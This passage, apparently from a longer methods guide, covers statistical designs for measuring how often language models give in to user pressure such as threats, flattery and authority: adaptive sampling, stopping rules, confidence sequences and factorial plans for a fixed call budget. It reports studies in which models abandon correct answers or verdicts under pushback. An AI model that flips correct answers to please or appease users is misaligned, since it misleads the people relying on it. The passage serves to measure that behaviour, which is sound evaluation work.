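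The evaluator can prevent this by setting a minimum number of calls for every condition, based on the smallest failure rate that matters. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 calls without a failure, so the budget of 16,000 calls is too small to do this for each of the 64 conditions separately.

A rule that aims for equal precision in every cell gives even fewer calls to cells where failures are rare. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how to divide repeated ratings by a model judge among replies to minimize the largest error in any reply's average score. The best shares are proportional to the variance of each reply's ratings instead of their standard deviation. In the example with flip rates of 50% and 2%, the shares become 93% and 7%. With 100 calls, both estimates have a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to be useful for a rate of 2%.

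The rule works better for judges. It first rates every reply the same number of times, then sends each new query to the reply with the highest value of a cautious upper estimate of its variance divided by its number of ratings so far. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 replies with two small judge models and four attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Its worst error was smaller than that of equal allocation in all eight combinations of judge and attribute. They conclude that it halves the number of queries needed, but with 50,000 queries it matched equal allocation with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations.

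These tests redrew ratings from a stored set of 30 per reply, and the results depended on the length of the first stage. The method worked well when it collected about 20 ratings per reply before adapting, but with about 11 it was no better than equal allocation by 50,000 queries. In a manipulation test, this method would reduce grading costs but not the number of calls to the model under test, and extra ratings would not correct a judge's bias.

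### Stopping at a chosen precision

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software decides when to stop sampling. In Pilditch (2026), *Knowing When to Stop*, each "grouping", such as one model on one task, has its own stopping decision. For yes-or-no scores, the statistical model is

log-odds of success on item *i* = *μ* + *γzᵢ*

where *μ* is the typical item's log-odds, *γ* is the spread between items and *zᵢ* comes from a standard normal distribution. The model shrinks the estimate for an item with few answers towards the others.

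The optstop software regularly recalculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the grouping's average success rate with 97% probability according to the model. It stops when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide or has almost stopped shrinking. It can also stop repeating single items early. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the 5-point limit, to avoid stopping before a rare success can appear.

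Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats. The software called the models live and ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials in each setting, but recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at that point would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores at that point differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

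Those percentages depend on how many trials the evaluator planned. Fixed samples of the same sizes also came close to the full results, within 1.7 points for yes-or-no scores. The advantage of optstop is that the evaluator doesn't need to know the right size in advance. In the running example, reaching its default precision in every condition would take too many calls. With σ² = 0.1, an interval 5 points wide takes about 750 calls per condition, or 48,000 for all 64. An evaluator with 16,000 calls would do better to stop when the main effects are precise enough.

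The interval may also be too narrow for claims about new items. The software averages the success rates of the items in the model, so the interval omits the uncertainty from sampling those items. In Pilditch's simulations with moderate differences between items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard for rare successes, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. That test set the safeguard's threshold at 10% instead of the default 1%, and an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger the safeguard at the default threshold. The safeguard also works only for success rates near zero. If an evaluator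 scores resistance to pressure as a success, a model that rarely gives in will score near 100%, and optstop may stop before the first flip. Scoring flips as 1 and resistance as 0 avoids this.

### Averages after adaptive sampling

Suppose an evaluator runs ten calls in each condition and adds 40 more wherever at least two fail. In a condition with a true failure rate of 20%, the evaluator has a 38% chance of stopping after ten calls, and the observed rate in those cases averages 7%. In the other 62% of cases, the extra calls dilute the early result, and the observed rate averages 21.5%. Overall, the observed rate averages 16%, below the true rate of 20%.

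*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains why averages tend to be too low when a sampling rule favours conditions with high results. If a condition's early average is too high by chance, the rule keeps sampling it and later data correct the error, but if the early average is too low, the rule stops sampling the condition and the error remains. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can also be positive if the results determine when sampling stops or which condition the researcher reports. When an evaluator samples adaptively and reports the worst condition, both the sampling and the choice of condition can bias the estimate.

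The simplest remedy is to use the first-stage results to choose where to sample and only the second-stage results for the estimate. If the second-stage sample size is fixed, each condition's average is then unbiased, but the estimate excludes the first-stage data. To use all the data, the evaluator can record the probability of each sampling choice and weight each result by the inverse of that probability.

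*CELEUS* (2026) combines this weighting with predictions for the items not yet scored. If the algorithm chooses item *i* with probability *q* out of *N* items, that step's estimate includes the difference between the observed and predicted outcomes, multiplied by 1/(*Nq*). The estimate stays unbiased as long as every remaining item has some chance of selection. But with 500 items and *q* = 1/5,000, one surprising answer can move that step's estimate by 1,000 percentage points, so *CELEUS* sets a minimum for *q*. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, proved that very small selection probabilities can make the interval narrow more slowly. In their experiments on synthetic data, choosing items uniformly at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

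### Checking the interval after every batch

An ordinary 95% confidence interval, computed once at a planned sample size, has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the evaluator checks the interval at ten equally spaced points during the run, the chance that it misses at least once is about 19%. Stopping as soon as a threat's effect looks significant therefore raises the false positive rate. Stopping when the interval is narrow can also end the evaluation too early, because the standard interval has zero width until the first flip.

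If the evaluator needs only a few checks, the easiest solution is to divide the 5% error probability equally among them. With four checks, each needs a 98.75% interval, which is about 27% wider than a 95% one. A *confidence sequence* allows any number of checks, with a 95% probability that all of its intervals contain the true value.

Hsu and Shekhar build such sequences from imaginary bets, as does *CELEUS*. For each possible flip rate, the evaluator keeps an account that starts at 1. To bet against a rate of 20%, for example, the evaluator could multiply the account by 2.6 after a flip and by 0.6 after any other answer. If 20% is correct, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the account doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the account ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. Four flips in the first five calls would bring it to about 27, and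 the evaluator could rule out 20% immediately. The confidence sequence contains every rate whose account has not reached 20.

In tests on real evaluation tasks, *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored samples than its baselines. However, its selection rule uses the tested model's outputs on the whole pool, so it reduces the labels and judgments needed, but not the calls to that model. Hsu and Shekhar choose each item using predictions from earlier models' results and the new model's answers so far. The new model has to answer only the chosen items, so this method could also reduce calls.

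Pilditch argues that conclusions from Bayesian methods such as optstop remain valid under any stopping rule, because they depend only on the data and the prior. This validity relies on the statistical model being right, and it does not guarantee that 95% intervals will contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations.

### Different items for different conditions

Adaptive tests give different models different items. In ATLAS, two models' tests shared 11% to 23% of their items, or five to nine items in a 41-item test. The evaluator therefore loses most of the benefit of pairing, and the comparison depends on the item parameters being right for both models.

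The same problem can arise within one model. If a threat makes the model fail more often, an adaptive test under the threat will move to easier items than one under the neutral prompt. The difference between the two ability estimates then mixes the threat's effect with any difference in how vulnerable the easier items are to it. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose items adaptively but run each one under every planned condition before choosing the next. Jo and Wilson similarly treat all versions of a reworded question as one cluster in an adaptive test. The items would still need to be calibrated for susceptibility as well as ability.

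### Dropping conditions

Dropping conditions early saves calls but risks removing the worst one. Suppose the worst of 64 conditions has a failure rate of 5% and the others have a rate of 1%. Dropping every condition with no failures in its first 20 calls would remove about 82% of the others, but it would also have a 36% chance of removing the worst. Waiting until each condition has had 60 calls reduces that chance to below 5% but uses 3,840 calls in total.

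Dropping conditions also unbalances the factorial design. If most of the remaining conditions with a threat also include flattery, the difference between threat and no threat will include part of flattery's effect. A regression can adjust for this only if it includes the right interactions. The evaluator can protect the main effects by finishing a balanced set of conditions first and using only the leftover calls for the search.

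If the provider updates the model during the run, concentrating later calls on a few conditions can also create a false effect, because those conditions will contain more answers from the new version. If each batch includes a few calls from every condition, in random order, the evaluator can detect such a change and compare conditions within a batch.

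## Worked comparison of designs with the same budget

The running example has six pressures and a budget of 16,000 calls, which allows several very different plans. The comparison again assumes planning values of τ² = 0.04 for variation in a pressure's effect between items and σ² = 0.10 for noise within a cell. The variance of an estimated main effect is then (0.04 + 0.40/calls per item) divided by the number of items.

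### Five plans

| Plan | Standard error of a main effect | Two-factor interactions | Chance of finding the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 items × 64 conditions | 1.36 points | All 15, standard error 1.6 | Over 90% |
| 500 items × 16 conditions × 2 repeats | 1.02 | Seven sums only | 25% |
| 500 items × 32 conditions | 1.02 | All 15, standard error 1.3 | 50% |
| 2,000 items × 8 rotated conditions | 0.67 | All 15, standard error 1.3 to 1.5 | About 90% |
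| 500 items × 7 conditions, one pressure at a time, × 4 repeats | 1.34 | None | 11% |

For the interaction column, we assume that each interaction also varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. For the last column, we assume that one condition, equally likely to be any of the 64, has an error rate of 30% and the other 63 have 20%. This column gives the chance that the plan includes the 30% condition and that this condition has the highest observed error rate.

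The full grid requires no assumption about interactions, but it can include only 250 items within the budget. Its main-effect estimates are therefore twice as uncertain as those from the rotated plan.

The two plans with 500 items and 32 calls per item measure main effects equally well, but the 16-condition plan estimates two-factor interactions only as seven aliased sums and relies on higher-order interactions being small. Its advantage is a repeat in every cell.

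The 32-condition plan mixes two-factor interactions only with four-factor ones. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* describes a medical experiment that used the same half fraction, ENACT, in which 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff each received one of 32 combinations of six changes to their clinical audit feedback. Splitting the evaluation items between the even and odd halves of the grid raises the chance of finding the worst condition from 50% to about 90% within the same budget.

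The rotated plan is the most precise for main effects, but it needs 2,000 items and leaves the effect on any single item ambiguous.

One-at-a-time testing uses 14,000 calls and measures each pressure only when the others are absent. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* gives an example in which 632 participants were enough to test seven components of a therapy together, while seven separate trials with the same power would need about 620 participants each. One-at-a-time testing of a model is less inefficient than separate trials because all six comparisons share the neutral prompt. Using 2,000 items without repeats would also take 14,000 calls and would lower its standard error to 1.10 points, still well above 0.67.

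### Checking the two assumptions

Published intervals provide a rough check on the planning values. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) asked 11 commercial models for verdicts on short moral stories, then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback. On stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict in all 21 trial runs, an opposing opinion from the user changed the verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than no pushback did (interval 12.7 to 22.4). The width of that interval implies a variance of 0.11 to 0.14 per story. With two replays in each condition, the planning values give τ² + σ² = 0.14, so the total looks about right for this model.

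The interval does not show how the total divides between τ² and σ². If all 0.14 were variation between items, the standard errors would be 2.4 points for the full grid, 1.7 for the plans with 32 calls per item and 0.8 for the rotated plan. If it were all noise within cells, every design would have a standard error of 0.6 points. Separating τ² from σ² requires the individual replies, which Huang and Zhang plan to release on publication.

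The flip rates in De Marez and colleagues suggest a τ² larger than 0.04. They read answers from the model's probabilities, so σ² is zero. They also kept only items that the model answered correctly without pressure, so a pressure's effect on each item is either 0 or 1. Their pooled flip rates range from 17% to 55%, and a model with a rate in that range has a τ² of 0.14 to 0.25. With τ² = 0.2, the standard errors become 2.8, 2.0 and 1.0 points. A main effect averaged over many combinations should vary less between items than these single-pressure effects, but 0.04 may still be too low for an outcome that switches sharply from right to wrong.

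In every case, the rotated plan is at least as precise as the others. The full grid and one-at-a-time testing are nearly equal in precision under the original assumptions, but the full grid is the least precise when τ² is larger.

### When only 500 items exist

The rotated plan loses its advantage if the evaluator can't get 2,000 items. Running each of 500 items under eight conditions with four repeats gives a standard error of 1.02 points at best, and 1.20 if interactions vary between items by 20 points. The best choice is then to run each item under 32 conditions, using the even half of the grid for some items and the odd half for the others.

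Rewording each question three times would produce 2,000 prompts, but not 2,000 independent items. If pressure has the same effect on all four versions of a question, the standard error is still 1.02 points.

For a claim about these 500 items only, both plans with 32 calls per item have a standard error of 0.50 points. The full grid on a random 250 items has a standard error of 1.02 points, because half the items are not tested. One-at-a-time testing has a standard error of 1.00 points.

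### When items react differently to combinations

On some items, the model might resist authority and flattery separately but not together. In the rotated plan, each item's estimate for one pressure includes two such interactions, and their variation between items does not cancel.

If each interaction has a standard deviation of τᵢₙₜ between items, the two together add τᵢₙₜ²/2 to the variance for each item. One-at-a-time testing picks up five interactions per pressure, which add 5τᵢₙₜ²/4. The table shows standard errors in points for τᵢₙₜ of 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

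| Plan | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 250 items × 64 conditions | 1.36 / 1.36 / 1.36 | 1.00 / 1.61 / 2.72 |
| 500 items × 32 conditions | 1.02 / 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.00 / 1.34 / 2.05 |
| 2,000 items × 8 rotated conditions | 0.67 / 0.74 / 0.92 | 1.34 / 1.48 / 1.84 |
| One pressure at a time | 1.34 / 1.67 / 2.41 | None |

The rotated plan remains the best for main effects until τᵢₙₜ reaches about 0.49, which would be an extreme amount of variation. For interactions, 32 conditions are better if items react similarly, and the rotated plan is better if they react very differently, because its larger number of items then matters more. (The rotated figures are for the 12 interactions that mix with main effects. The other three are slightly more precise.)

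### When each run is a long agent task

At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's price of about $1.84 per run, 16,000 runs would cost roughly $29,000. Suppose the evaluator can afford a tenth of that. Tasks are also scarce. According to Wang, leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100.

With 1,600 runs and the same planning values, running 100 tasks under 16 conditions gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Running 50 tasks under 32 conditions gives 3.2 points, and running 25 tasks under all 64 gives 4.3. Testing one factor at a time on 100 tasks with two repeats uses 1,400 runs and gives 3.7 points. The 16-condition fraction is the most precise of these designs, although it had no advantage in precision when calls were cheap.

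The evaluator can rotate the fraction's four versions across the tasks so that every condition runs on 25 tasks. That is too few to identify the worst condition, because an error rate of 20% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

Estimating main effects doesn't require repeated runs of the same cell, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that without them, an analyst can't separate run-to-run variation from the highest-order interaction. Using 95 tasks instead of 100 frees 80 runs to repeat randomly chosen cells and raises the standard error only to 2.6 points.

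### A complete plan for 16,000 calls

The plan below assumes that the evaluator has 1,160 items and wants conclusions about types of pressure, not particular sentences.

| Step | Design | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the quantity | | 0 |
| Sample the wordings | 12 for each pressure | 0 |
| Run a pilot | 40 items × 16 conditions × 2 repeats | 1,280 |
| Fix the fraction and run it | 720 items × 16 conditions | 11,520 |
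| Analyse by item and wording | | 0 |
| Resolve an ambiguous interaction | 400 fresh items × 4 conditions | 1,600 |
| Confirm the worst condition | The same 400 items × 4 conditions | 1,600 |
| Total | | 16,000 |

The main quantity to estimate is the average main effect of each pressure, in percentage points, on how often the model endorses a planted wrong answer. The secondary quantity is the error rate in the worst condition. Each pressure needs a narrow definition. Huang and Zhang found that ten models' rankings under opinions contradicting the model's answer were almost unrelated to their rankings under challenges such as "I don't think your answer is right", with an average correlation of −0.01. Combining the two as "disagreement" would therefore produce an average that describes neither.

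The choice of wordings can matter more than the choice of design. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested 12 new wordings of pressure, six from each of two writers, on three small models. The standard deviation of the effect across wordings was 8 to 13 points, although some of that is chance, since each model had only 23 to 37 eligible questions. On average, the new wordings were 13 to 29 points weaker than the study's standard script. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the published rates for four wordings of each type of pressure have standard deviations ranging from about 4 points for stated beliefs to 9 for flat statements.

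If the true figure is 8 points, using 12 wordings instead of one reduces this part of the standard error from 8 points to 2.3. The evaluator should fix the wordings before seeing any responses and give each item one wording of each pressure, so that every wording covers 60 items in the main run.

The pilot replaces the assumed σ² and τ² with estimates. With 40 items, an estimated τ² of 0.04 for one pressure would have a standard error of about 0.012, which is precise enough to detect a serious planning mistake. If the items come in related groups, Miller recommends drawing whole groups for this purpose.

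For the main run, the evaluator divides the 720 items at random among the four versions of the 16-condition fraction, 180 items each, before looking at any main results. The standard error of a main effect across items is 0.95 points. If interactions vary by 20 points, running eight conditions on 1,440 items would reduce it only to 0.87, a small gain for twice as many items. The extra items become more worthwhile if the pilot finds a much larger τ². Yu and colleagues sent their prompts in batches that each contained every condition, which also guards against changes in the model during the run.

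For a claim about the wordings used, the evaluator clusters the standard errors by item. Chandrahas provides software for this. For a claim about other wordings, the evaluator averages the effects within each wording and calculates the standard error from the spread of the 12 averages. With the values above, that standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval would use a multiplier of 2.20 because there are only 12 averages.

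The rotation separates each two-factor interaction from its aliases, with a standard error of 1.6 to 1.7 points, but only by comparing different items. The largest of the 15 estimates is also probably too high. The evaluator therefore retests the most important doubtful interaction, such as authority with flattery, by running all four combinations of those two pressures on each of 400 fresh items. Each item keeps one random setting of the other four pressures across its four runs, so the interaction of threat and certainty cancels.

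This follow-up has a standard error of 3.3 points, so it can reliably confirm only an interaction of about 9 points or more. If the main run suggests nothing that large, the calls are better used on the last step. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a similar order for five model-training settings, with a 16-run fraction for main effects and then a separate follow-up for interactions.

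The last 1,600 calls test the neutral prompt and the three conditions that looked worst in the main run on the same 400 fresh items. These items still count as fresh because the evaluator used only the main run to choose the three conditions. Each condition had only 180 responses in that run, so if all 64 had a true error rate of 20%, the highest observed rate would be about 27%. If one condition is truly 10 points worse than the rest, testing three candidates instead of one raises the chance of including it from about 80% to 92%.

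At an error rate of 30%, each candidate's new estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points. The evaluator should report all three estimates, because if the conditions are equally bad, the highest estimate would still be up to 2 points too high on average. Huang and Zhang ran a comparable check with 80 fresh items and reworded pushback. Their main contrast measured how much better models' rankings agreed within a type of pushback than between types. It fell from 0.86 to 0.65 but remained clearly above zero.
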